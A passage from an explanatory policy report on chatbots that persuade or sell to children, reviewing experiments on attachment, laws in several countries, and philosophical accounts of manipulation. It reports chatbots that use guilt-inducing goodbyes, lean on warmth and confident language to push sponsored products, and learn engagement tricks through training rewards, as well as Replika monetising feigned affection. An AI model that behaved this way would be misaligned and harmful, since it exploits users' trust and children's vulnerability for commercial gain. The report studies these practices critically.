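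These effects are small in absolute terms, since even the most effective tactic gained less than a minute and a half. People also had to send the goodbye when the researchers told them to, so they may not have wanted to leave yet. The last column is more worrying because people rated every tactic as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but the promise of one more thing did not make them more inclined to quit. A company could therefore use the most effective tactic with little damage to its reputation.

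De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether that tactic worked better after a longer conversation, and found no difference between 5 and 15 minutes. The tactic therefore doesn't need a relationship to work, but the result is weak evidence about what a relationship would add, because people are unlikely to become attached to a chatbot in ten extra minutes.

### Warmth, memory and weeks of contact

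A friendly manner does not necessarily make a chatbot more persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 British adults read experts' advice on the budget for a fictional flood barrier, then talked to an assistant that argued against the advice. Some versions of the assistant used praise and emojis, and some explained things through the participant's job or hobbies. Each feature alone made the assistant less persuasive, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. An assistant with both features was about as persuasive as one with neither.

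Neither addition detectably changed what people decided. With each assistant, more than half of the people who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it. The experiment had no group without an assistant, so we can't tell whether some of them would have changed their minds anyway. It also tested emojis and compliments, which are very different from affection.

Other research on tailoring is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that tailoring political arguments to the person had only a small effect on persuasion, as reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). But Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages were more persuasive when they matched people's personality or politics, including in consumer marketing.

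In a five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice each day. The chatbot had access to earlier conversations for one group, a questionnaire profile for another, and neither for the third. In all three groups, people came to feel closer to the chatbot and more willing to take its advice as the days passed. Access to earlier conversations did not speed up either change, but people in that group did reveal more about themselves over the five days.

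The daily increases are less certain than the comparisons between groups. Everyone had five conversations, so there was no group with less contact for comparison. About a tenth of participants also dropped out, perhaps because they liked the chatbot less, and the analysis excluded them.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the trial with the most conversations, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model's internal activity so that some versions avoided a relationship with the user and others sought one, for example by joking, claiming feelings and showing interest. 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

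On scales from 0 to 100, people with a relationship-seeking version were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, wanted future AI companionship 6 points more, and rated the chatbot 14 points higher on a scale from tool to friend. They found it much more engaging than the cold versions at first, but most of that difference had disappeared by the end of the month, while their sadness at parting had grown. Moderately warm versions, not the most effusive ones, produced the strongest attachment. Memory again had little effect, although it made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend.

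Kirk and colleagues' closest measure to persuasion was reliance, which included acting on the chatbot's advice. A relationship-seeking chatbot raised reliance by only 2.7 points. Talking about personal and emotional matters instead of politics raised it by 8.6 points, and this gap widened over the month. The topic of conversation may therefore matter more than the chatbot's warmth. If so, a child who confides in an ordinary homework assistant would be a greater concern than one who jokes with a cartoon fox chatbot, though nobody has tested this on children.

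Kirk and colleagues did not try to sell anything to the people who had become attached, so their trial cannot show whether attachment leads to purchases. Children with a strong tie to a YouTuber thought no worse of a brand when they understood he was selling it, but that result was fragile, and the YouTuber, unlike a conversational AI, could not reply to them.

A voice and a face may make a chatbot more persuasive than friendly wording does. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) had 576 American adults choose between products on a screen. Beforehand, participants talked about packaging and the environment with a text chatbot or one of four talking avatars, or had no conversation. All four avatars led people to choose greener products than the text chatbot did, and the text chatbot did about as well as no conversation. The avatars did not differ significantly from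 one another, so a beluga whale had no clear advantage over an unnamed woman. The choices were hypothetical, as participants did not buy or receive the products.

### Do children follow robots?

The participants in the trials of selling, disclosure, goodbyes, warmth and memory were all adults. The clearest evidence that children may respond differently comes from an experiment with robots. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) used the psychologist Solomon Asch's test of group pressure, in which a person hears several others say which of three lines is as long as a fourth, then gives their own answer. The task is easy, but in 12 of the 18 rounds the others all give the same wrong answer.

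Vollmer and colleagues had 22 children aged seven to nine do a task in a group with three small humanoid robots, and another 21 do it alone. In the rounds where the robots were wrong, the children with robots made more mistakes than those who worked alone, and 74% of their mistakes matched the robots' answer, compared with about half expected by chance. They did no worse in the other rounds, so distraction alone doesn't explain the extra mistakes. The 20 adults who sat with robots were as accurate as adults who worked alone, although adults did conform to a group of people.

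The samples are small, and the researchers did not test children with a group of peers, so robots may influence children less than classmates do. Some children may also have assumed that the adult running the experiment trusted the robots. Vollmer and colleagues asked whether robots that recommend products would get more compliance than ordinary advertising, but did not test this.

Children's own accounts of how far they follow a robot are unreliable. In *Who will you imitate?*, most of the children who played an imitation game with a robot at school said they had copied it. Videos showed that they had copied its odd movements less than they claimed. They may have given the answer they thought was right.

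Young children consider accuracy when deciding whether to trust a machine. Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a person and a robot naming objects. The children preferred to learn a new word from whichever had named familiar objects correctly, and tended to prefer the robot when both had been right. Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans* reports that, among children aged three to five, the younger ones accepted new information more readily from an inaccurate person than from an inaccurate robot. In a word-guessing game with 168 children aged four to seven, the older children trusted their partner less than the younger ones did, and became especially sceptical after it made errors.

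Checking whether a source has been right before helps people spot an incompetent source, but it is much less useful against a competent one with something to sell. If a chatbot has given a ten-year-old correct answers about fractions and volcanoes all term, she has good reason to trust it on facts, but she cannot tell from its accuracy that somebody paid for its advice on trainers.

### What children make of chatbots

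There is less evidence about language-model chatbots. SickKids' *The Rise of AI Companions*, a policy brief from a Canadian children's hospital, reports that children are less likely to challenge answers or spot errors from an AI system than from a person. The brief gives no ages or numbers, so the size of the difference is unclear.

In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), students built their own chatbots. Those aged 8 to 13 made their chatbots sound more confident and cared more about social and emotional qualities. Those aged 14 to 18 wanted more transparency and said that their trust depended on a chatbot admitting its limits. Middle-school students trusted their chatbots more than the quality of the designs justified. The younger students' preference for confidence could make them more vulnerable to a sales chatbot, because the models that Salvi and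 colleagues tested used noticeably more confident language about sponsored books than about others.

It would help to know whether a child thinks a chatbot has feelings or wants something from her. Vollmer and colleagues did not establish how the children in their experiment saw the robots. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot made adults somewhat more likely to believe that AI systems are conscious. If children's beliefs shift similarly, a child might buy the premium plan because she thinks the fox would be lonely without her.

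A child can believe that a chatbot is only a machine and still not know that a company profits when she buys something it recommends. The nearest evidence comes from a survey about search engines, in which few of the Chinese children understood that companies pay for some of the results. A company's financial interest is probably no easier to see in a conversation, where the replies come from a character with a name.

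None of these experiments measured whether a language model can sell something to a child. The adult results are a better guide to whether children would notice persuasion than to whether they would buy. Children overlook advertisements on web pages that adults spot, so if fewer than a quarter of adults notice that a chatbot is steering them, children are unlikely to do better. Disclosing the chatbot's intent would probably also help children less than adults, because many children of 11 or 12 don't understand what it means to persuade someone.

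How much a child would buy is harder to predict. She may argue back less than an adult, which would make her easier to sell to. But the chatbots in the book experiment persuaded partly through long written descriptions, which were about 67 words longer for sponsored books than for others, and a seven-year-old may not read that far. She wouldn't have to if the chatbot spoke.

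## What do current laws forbid AI systems to do to minors?

As of December 2026, two largely separate sets of rules govern what chatbots may do to minors. Consumer and advertising laws restrict selling, but most of them predate chatbots that can hold a long conversation. Newer chatbot laws deal with sexual content, self-harm and emotional dependence, and seldom mention selling. Neither set focuses on chatbots that use a child's affection to sell them something, although a Washington State law will address this from 2027.

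### Urging children to buy

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including advertisements that directly urge children to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it for them. So an authority doesn't have to show that the advertisement misled any child. The ban also applies to companies promoting their own products, so it can cover the cartoon fox's request for a subscription as well as paid advice about trainers.

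What the law forbids depends largely on what counts as directly urging children to buy. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered an online game, *Runes of Magic*, whose publisher invited players to grab a bargain and improve their armour and weapons. The court ruled that this directly urged children to buy, partly because the text used the informal "du" and words typical of children's speech. Companion chatbots routinely talk this way. In 2024 the Dutch consumer authority fined Epic Games about €1.1 million over its game *Fortnite*, partly for phrases such as "Get it now".

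These decisions would help against a chatbot that tells a child to unlock its paid version, but less against the one Salvi and colleagues tested, which steered adults by praising some books and attaching caveats to others. If a chatbot tells a ten-year-old that one pair of trainers is great and another wears out quickly, it hasn't urged her to do anything. The directive's general rules against misleading and aggressive selling might still apply, but the authority would then have to show a likely effect on what people buy. Britain kept the ban on direct urging after leaving the EU.

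On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with the Digital Fairness Act. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would keep the substance of the old rules and let the Commission itself fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for widespread infringements. It would also prohibit traders from using online interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers, and these interfaces could include chatbots.

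The proposal would separately forbid influencers from urging minors to buy and from hiding that they are selling. It defines an influencer as a trader who uses their popularity with an audience to promote products for payment. A chatbot is not a trader, so these rules probably wouldn't apply to the fox, however popular it was. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well where AI agents are involved. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and the new rules would apply only a year after the Act enters into force.

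### Profiling and children's data

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty are minors. Profiling here means automated analysis of personal data to predict something about a person, such as her interests. The ban would clearly apply if Meta used a Belgian teenager's AI chats to choose her advertisements on Instagram.

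It is less useful inside a chatbot. An online platform distributes its users' posts to the public, but a private conversation with a chatbot reaches nobody else, so an app that offers only such conversations may not count as a platform. An advertisement based only on the question a child has just typed may not involve profiling. The Act also defines an advertisement as something a platform shows for payment, which excludes the fox's promotion of its own subscription.

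The same article requires platforms open to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. In non-binding guidelines from July 2025, the Commission advised platforms not to exploit minors' lack of commercial literacy and not to turn on AI chatbots for them automatically.

The Digital Fairness Act would extend the ban on profiling minors for advertisements to traders that are not platforms. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, companies would not have to collect more data to find out who is a minor. The Commission's preferred option had also included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising omits it.

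American law controls the collection of children's data more than its use in persuasion. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires services that are aimed at children under 13, or that know a user is under 13, to get a parent's consent before collecting the child's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission tightened its rule under the Act in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply. Companies now need separate consent before they share a child's data with another company for targeted advertising. But once a parent has agreed to the collection, the rule does little to stop a chatbot from using the data to persuade the child, for example by mentioning a quarrel with a friend just before it recommends a game.

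### Does Quebec's ban cover a chatbot?

Quebec's ban on advertising to children does not exclude chatbots. It does not specify a medium, and it covers any message that promotes goods or a service, whether or not anyone paid for it. A chatbot's sponsored recommendation and its request to subscribe would therefore both count as advertising.

It is harder to decide whether a chatbot's message is directed at children under 13. Under the law, this depends on the product, the presentation, and the time and place. For an app with a cartoon fox, all of these point to children. The answer is less clear for a general assistant with a minimum age of 13, because its operator can argue that it offers an adult service and that an eleven-year-old should not be using it. But if she has mentioned her primary school and the assistant recommends a doll in language suited to her age, the product and the presentation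 count against the operator. No court appears to have ruled on such a case. The ban would not apply to a chatbot that persuaded her to go on a crash diet without promoting anything.

### Exploiting a child's age

The EU's AI Act deals with manipulation more directly. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that meet all of these conditions:

1. The system exploits a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation.
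2. Its objective or effect is to distort that person's behaviour materially.
3. The distortion causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

A company can break this rule without intending to, because an effect is enough. That matters for chatbots that became persuasive in training without anyone telling them to persuade. Under the Commission's February 2025 guidelines, the harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Their examples include an AI toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges and a game that uses unpredictable rewards to keep them playing compulsively.

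The requirement of significant harm excludes most selling. A child who spends five euros on a subscription has hardly suffered significant harm, even if the chatbot exploited her age to get the money. In its case against the Santa Claus telephone lines, the FTC could add up small losses across many households, but this part of Article 5 requires significant harm to an individual. A separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques does cover harm to a group. The Act's preamble also states that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

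Emotional dependence fits the article better because the preamble recognises that harm can accumulate over time, but an authority would have to show that the chatbot, rather than the loneliness that led a teenager to it, was likely to cause the harm. A heading in BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report from the European consumers' organisation, calls the Act's safeguards "feeble". Roeingh (2026) notes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that legislators did not design the Act with relationships between people and chatbots in mind.

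Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has also required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. If children use the service, providers have to consider what is obvious to a child. However, learning that they were talking to an AI system did not make adults harder to persuade, and the article does not require a chatbot to disclose what it is trying to sell or who benefits.

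### Europe's proposed rules on dependence

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* of 17 September 2026 contains more specific rules. It would bar children under 15 from creating accounts on their own on certain social networks and video platforms. It would set no such minimum age for chatbots, although the European Parliament had called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions in a non-binding resolution in November 2025.

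Many children below either age already use chatbots. In a YouGov survey reported in Galissaire's *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (2026), 40% of French 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while only 26% of parents thought their children did. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14% confided in it.

The KIDS Act would require chatbot providers to avoid simulating personal relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot could not use what a minor had told it in earlier conversations, except where necessary for safety. Social networks and games could not switch on a built-in chatbot automatically or encourage minors to use it. These duties would apply to general assistants as well as companion chatbots. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology,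 said that chatbots could no longer play the part of "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

Roeingh doubts that providers can tell in advance when attachment will become dependence. A chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday and says it missed her has done nothing obviously harmful, but the same behaviour every day for months might make her rely on it. The duties he describes don't mention selling, but they could make it harder, because a chatbot that forgets each conversation can't later use what a child confided to sell her something.

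### American state laws

*AI Chatbots* (JCOTS, 2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, counts 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares a narrower group of 12 laws. Those of New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September, and the others take effect in 2027. All 12 require providers to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have procedures for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Ten also have stricter rules for minors, which generally cover sexual content, emotional dependence, and points or rewards that keep users chatting.

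California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026 and mostly concerns dangerous content. It requires operators to tell minors that they are talking to AI, remind them to take breaks, and prevent sexually explicit material. Legislators removed a provision from an earlier version that would have restricted unpredictable rewards.

California's legislature also passed AB 1064 in 2025, which would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or have sexually explicit interactions with them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it could amount to a ban on minors using these chatbots at all.

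In September 2026 he signed a different bill, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits how long minors may talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that operators must determine every user's age or protect everyone as a minor. A California ballot initiative drafted in January 2026, the *Parents Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), proposed requiring companies to get parental consent before targeting advertising at children.

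New York's new law, S9051B, restricts the style of conversation in much more detail. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) sets out 12 kinds of feature that companies may not offer to minors, or to anyone whose age they have not checked. They include:

- suggesting that the chatbot has human emotions or a personal relationship with the user,
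- flattery, personal opinions and emotional appeals,
- using personal matters that the user revealed more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session,
- encouraging secrecy or isolation.

None of the 12 is about advertising, but together they would remove many of the ways a chatbot could use a relationship to sell things. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the bill sponsor's memo describes this kind of pressure, citing chatbots that simulate sadness when young users try to leave, so that guilt keeps the users there.

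However, the law exempts a chatbot offered solely for customer service or information about a business's products, as long as it can't discuss anything else. A toy company's chatbot that talks only about the company's toys could therefore apparently flatter a child without breaking the law. The law's text gives 1 January 2027 as the starting date, but Bot Mutiny found a news report that gives 1 June instead. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

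Washington's HB 2225 comes closest to a rule on relational persuasion. It forbids using manipulative engagement techniques on minors, including asking for gifts, in-app purchases or other spending presented as necessary to maintain the relationship with the chatbot. A chatbot could still recommend another company's product in a friendly way.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, objects that many bills copy age checks, content restrictions and blanket bans from social media policy, where they did not work. She prefers parental controls and narrow safeguards against documented harms. JCOTS concedes there is little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm in the general population. It still recommends legislation, arguing that voluntary commitments largely failed with social media and that waiting for better evidence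 has its own risks.

### Federal bills

Congress is considering several bills on chatbots and minors, but it had not passed a general law when JCOTS reported in August. A White House order discourages states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempts laws that protect children, which may be one reason states have focused on minors.

The GUARD Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. Senator Jon Husted's CHAT Act mainly addresses sexual content and harmful behaviour, although its sponsors also worry about emotional dependence, as Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the CHAT Act* explains. Another Senate bill, *S 4199*, is unusual in naming "deceptive advertising" among the risks Congress should protect minors from, along with prolonged engagement and invasive privacy practices.

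### Australia, Britain and China

Australia's industry codes, which the eSafety Commissioner enforces, have covered AI companions since March 2026. They require services to keep children away from sexual content and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but they hardly address dependence or selling.

Britain's Online Safety Act also focuses on content and has no provision written for AI companions. According to Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality*, the government plans to set an age limit for chatbots designed for sexual role-play and to restrict "similar intimate functionalities" for under-18s on other chatbots. Those restrictions could extend to emotional dependence, depending on how the government defines intimacy.

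China goes further on dependence and spending. Its rules for human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, bar companies from offering minors virtual relatives or partners. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 also prohibited companies from using emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions, and required a mode that let parents limit a child's time and prevent spending.

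### How the rules would apply to one request

Applying the rules to two messages to a nine-year-old makes the differences clearer. In the first, the cartoon fox writes that it would love her to unlock its paid version so that they can talk for longer. In the second, it writes only that the paid version allows longer conversations.

| Rule | Emotional request | Neutral information |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on urging children to buy | Probably forbidden | Probably allowed |
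| EU Digital Services Act, ban on profiling | Allowed, since nobody paid for an advertisement | Allowed |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Forbidden only if significant harm is likely | Almost certainly allowed |
| Quebec's advertising ban | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| New York, from 2027 | Probably forbidden, because the fox claims a feeling | Probably allowed |
| Washington, from 2027 | Probably forbidden, because it links payment to the relationship | Probably allowed |
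| Australia's codes | Allowed | Allowed |

Only Quebec's ban is likely to forbid both messages, because the other rules don't prohibit advertising to children as such. The rules that forbid only the emotional request still allow the company to rewrite it.

### Enforcement so far

Regulators have investigated chatbot companies over minors, but there is little sign of cases about chatbots selling to minors in conversation. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. It asked how they make money from users' engagement, test for harm and enforce age limits. The inquiry is a study and does not accuse any company of breaking the law. Despite the limit that Congress imposed in 1980, the FTC could bring an unfairness case against a particular company whose chatbot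 exploited a child.

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risk to minors. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million because it had no valid legal basis for using people's data and no effective age check. Under data law, the authority could act without proving that Replika had manipulated anyone. In Australia, the eSafety Commissioner sent legal notices to four companion chatbot companies in October 2025, asking how they protected children from sexual content and self-harm.

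The EU's consumer authorities have acted against game companies under the ban on urging children to buy things. In March 2025 they began a joint action against the maker of *Star Stable Online*, a horse-riding game popular with girls, over directly urging children to buy in-game currency and pressuring them to do it quickly. A chatbot that did the same in a private conversation would be harder to catch, because investigators would need the transcript.

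### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

American companies can challenge many of these laws under the First Amendment if what a chatbot writes is protected speech. The best-known ruling on that question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. He had spent months talking with characters on its app, Character.AI.

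The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the public has a right to receive speech whether or not a human wrote it. It compared its chatbot's replies to dialogue in video games, which the Supreme Court treats as protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the replies were speech. She found that the company had compared chatbots to other media without explaining why words put together by a language model are expression. She also let Garcia argue that the app was a defective product, but only where the claim concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

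The ruling only let the case continue. It did not decide that chatbot output lacks protection, and it doesn't bind other courts. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families, so no appeals court will decide the question in this case.

One argument for protecting chatbot output as speech is that developers choose what values and manner a chatbot should have, much as an editor chooses what to print. Another is that users have an interest in what they read, whoever produced it, as when a teenager asks a chatbot about contraception or religion. An argument against protection is that nobody at the company may have intended, or even foreseen, a particular reply, so it is hard to say whose message the law would be suppressing. The argument about users is the stronger one for protection because it doesn't depend on identifying a speaker.

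The dispute over whether a chatbot's replies are speech matters less for advertising. Even if they are, a paid recommendation would probably count as commercial speech, which courts protect less under *Central Hudson* and not at all if it is misleading. New York's law is more open to challenge because it forbids a chatbot to offer minors its "personal opinions" on anything, even when nothing is for sale. If a court considered those opinions speech, it might demand a very strong justification. A limit on memory or conversation time would be easier to defend as regulation of a product.

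Age checks raise a separate problem because adults have to go through them too. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where a large share of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. It reasoned that Texas may keep such material from children and that adults have no right to avoid proving their age to get it. Most of what a chatbot writes is legal for a child to read, so the same reasoning may not support age checks for an ordinary assistant.

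## Do the reasons for the advertising bans apply to AI systems?

Some of the reasons for banning advertising to children apply to chatbots better than others. The objection that sellers exploit trust applies better to chatbots than it did to most television commercials. The objection that children cannot recognise persuasion also applies, but adults often miss persuasion by a chatbot too, so it no longer explains on its own why children need special rules. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each reason supports restricting each kind of conversational persuasion.

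| Reason for a ban | Labelled advertisement | Paid recommendation | Self-promotion | Nothing for sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children cannot recognise persuasion | Applies to young children | Applies, but also to many adults | Applies in part | Unclear if nobody intended it |
| Sellers exploit trust and inexperience | Weak, unless it uses what the child confided | Strong | Strong | Applies if someone uses her trust for their own ends |
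| The product is harmful | Depends on the product | Depends on the product | Applies only if the chatbot itself is harmful | Depends on what it encourages |
| Advertising undermines parents' authority and budget | Applies | Applies | Applies | Authority only |
| Childhood should be free of commerce | Applies | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |

### What would a child have to recognise?

When a labelled advertisement appears below a chat, a child has to recognise much the same things as on television, namely that it is an advertisement and that somebody wants her to buy what it shows. A paid recommendation is harder to recognise because she has to suspect that a company paid for it, although nothing in the wording shows this. But there is still a sponsor whose intent she could learn about if someone told her.

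The cartoon fox's request for a subscription is easier to notice because it mentions paying. But the child may still not realize that a company wants the money, and that the fox's affection is part of how the company asks for it.

The reasons for the advertising bans are harder to apply to persuasion that emerges from training. Suppose a company rewards its model whenever a user comes back the next day, and the model learns to end evening chats by promising to tell a secret tomorrow. That promise could keep children awake, but no engineer wrote it or intended that effect.

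*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes incentive, intent, covertness and harm, which people often confuse when they talk about manipulation. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward in training. It has intent, in the paper's sense, if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective, which does not imply that it is conscious. The fox's promise clearly has an incentive behind it, but intent is hard to establish because researchers do not agree on how to measure it. A model can also learn manipulative behaviour without such an incentive, by imitating people in its training text. In every case, Carroll and colleagues hold the designers responsible for making the system safe.

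Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can manipulate a person without meaning to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes several views. One is that manipulation requires no intention. Another is that intention is necessary, so an algorithm that merely optimises engagement manipulates nobody. According to the entry, many readers will probably find both views unappealing. Marcia Baron takes a middle position, that people manipulate someone if they aim to get that person to do something and are reckless about how they do it, even if they are unaware of the aim. The fox's company fits this description fairly well, since it wanted return visits and did not check how the model got them.

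In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) argues that manipulation does not require human intention. On his account, influence is manipulative if it aims at an effect and the means were not chosen to show the person good reasons. In one of his examples, software tests different web page designs and automatically keeps whichever sells most. If the winning design tricks customers, the site's owner has manipulated them through indifference, without planning to. The fox's secret would count as manipulation for the same reason.

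Klenk admits that his test might classify all generative AI as manipulative, which would make the test useless. It also seems too broad when applied to how adults persuade small children. A father who turns toothbrushing into a game about catching crocodiles has chosen what works, even though a lecture on tooth decay would have given his three-year-old daughter better reasons to brush. Few people would call him manipulative. In his case, it matters more that he wants her teeth to be healthy and gains nothing at her expense.

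Deciding who is responsible for the fox's behavior is easier. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that we can attribute an intention to an AI system based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects. Relying on foreseeable effects is similar to negligence, where a company is liable for harm it should have foreseen. A company that rewards its model for return visits can foresee that the model will learn ways to produce them.

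The argument about recognition can therefore apply even when nobody intended to persuade, if children need to recognise the company's interest rather than someone's intent. The company earns more when a child comes back, whether or not anybody planned the sentence that brought her back. But this is probably harder for her to grasp than a toy company's wish to sell a doll, because the fox isn't asking her to buy anything.

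### If adults miss it too

Fewer than a quarter of the adults who used a persuasive shopping chatbot noticed any steering. If we protect children because they cannot recognise persuasion, it seems we should protect adults too. One can accept this, since hidden paid recommendations wrong adults as well as children, and a general consumer law could forbid them for everyone. But then the argument no longer supports a special rule for children.

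A special rule for children is justified only if they differ from adults in some way even when neither group notices the persuasion. One possible difference is how they respond to being told about it. Disclosure can help adults resist, as it did with the political chatbot, but a seven-year-old may not understand it. This is a good argument for a rule covering the youngest children, but it weakens as they approach their teens, and nobody appears to have tested such a disclosure on children.

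Relying mainly on teaching children to spot persuasion would also be a mistake. Klenk warns that defining manipulation as hidden influence shifts the burden onto victims, because it suggests that they should get better at uncovering the influence. He would rather regulate the manipulators.

Children may also depend on a chatbot more than adults do. An adult can compare its advice with a friend's or with past purchases, while a child has less to compare it with. Claypool (2026), in *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen, cites a survey in which about a third of American teenagers had chosen to discuss something important with an AI companion instead of a person. In a British survey, 12% of the young people who used companions did so because they had nobody else to talk to, rising to 23% among those with disabilities or other needs for extra support.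 These figures don't measure whether young people buy what a chatbot recommends. Lonely adults depend on chatbots too, so age is only a rough guide to dependence.

A better reason for treating children differently is that their preferences are still forming. If a chatbot steers an adult to the wrong thriller, she can tell that she dislikes it because she knows what she likes. But a chatbot that talks to a nine-year-old every day may help form the taste she later uses to judge its advice.

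This is difficult to turn into a test. Carroll and colleagues discuss comparing how people's preferences changed with how they would have changed without the system, or asking people afterwards whether they approve of the change. The comparison is hard to make for a child because her preferences change quickly anyway, and her approval may result from the influence. Parents, teachers and friends also shape her tastes, and not all of this is wrong, so the argument needs a standard for who may shape them and for whose benefit.

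### Keeping sellers out of personal conversations

Figueroa argues that companies should not sell things in conversations that users take to be personal. He starts from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that each social setting, such as a friendship or a medical appointment, has its own norms about what people may do with what they learn there. People talk to a companion chatbot to feel understood, and read its replies much as they would a friend's. Suppose a user confesses to low self-esteem, and the chatbot sympathises and then recommends a beauty product in the same tone. The company is using signs of care to sell something. Figueroa objects to this even if everything the chatbot writes about the product is true, because it turns a personal conversation into a sales pitch without the user's knowledge.

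He would therefore forbid advertising in an AI companion's dialogue or in its character's voice. He would still allow a customer service chatbot to sell hotel rooms, because people don't use it for friendship.

Figueroa's argument concerns users of all ages, but it applies especially well to children. It doesn't depend on how well a child understands advertising, so it also covers a twelve-year-old who knows that companies want her money. The FCC gave a similar reason for restricting host selling around children's programmes, which aired at set times, but a child can talk to a companion chatbot at any hour.

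It is less clear whether a label would satisfy Figueroa. In some places he objects only to undisclosed promotion, and in others he wants the dialogue free of advertising altogether. For children, the stricter position seems necessary, because a child who is very attached to a character may understand that it is selling something and not mind.

Figueroa also cites the FTC's 1997 action over Joe Camel, a cartoon camel that advertised cigarettes, as an example of regulators objecting to salesmanship disguised as children's entertainment. The case is a weak precedent for restricting the promotion of trainers or a subscription, because cigarettes are deadly and illegal to sell to children. The FTC therefore had a reason to act whether or not the advertising was disguised as entertainment.

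A service that advertises only its own product is a harder test for the argument. Figueroa recounts that the researcher Claire Boine downloaded the companion app Replika and set it to be a friend. Within three minutes, after 16 messages, the chatbot wrote that it missed her and offered to send a selfie. The app then showed a blurred, sexually suggestive picture and invited her to pay for a subscription to see it clearly. The company was selling the friendship itself, with no outside advertiser involved.

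One could still apply Figueroa's rule here by moving the sale out of the conversation. The fox would never mention money, and the company would explain its prices to a parent on a separate page. That would stop the fox from using a child's affection to ask for payment, but the company would still have a reason to make the child reluctant to leave. If subscribers who feel needed stay longer, a fox that never mentions the price can still earn the company money by writing that it waited for her all day. Figueroa's rule does little to keep training from rewarding such messages.

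General assistants cause another difficulty because one conversation can be both commercial and personal. A girl may ask for birthday present ideas for a friend, which invites product recommendations, and two messages later explain that the friend has stopped speaking to her. A rule for companion apps would not cover this conversation, while a rule for personal conversations would require the system to detect the change of subject and then stop selling.

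### Harm, parents and commerce

The argument from harmful products easily applies to AI systems. If advertising sweets to children is bad for their health, it makes little difference whether a cartoon or a chatbot advertises them. But this argument is no reason to restrict a chatbot that recommends a library book, even if the recommendation is sponsored.

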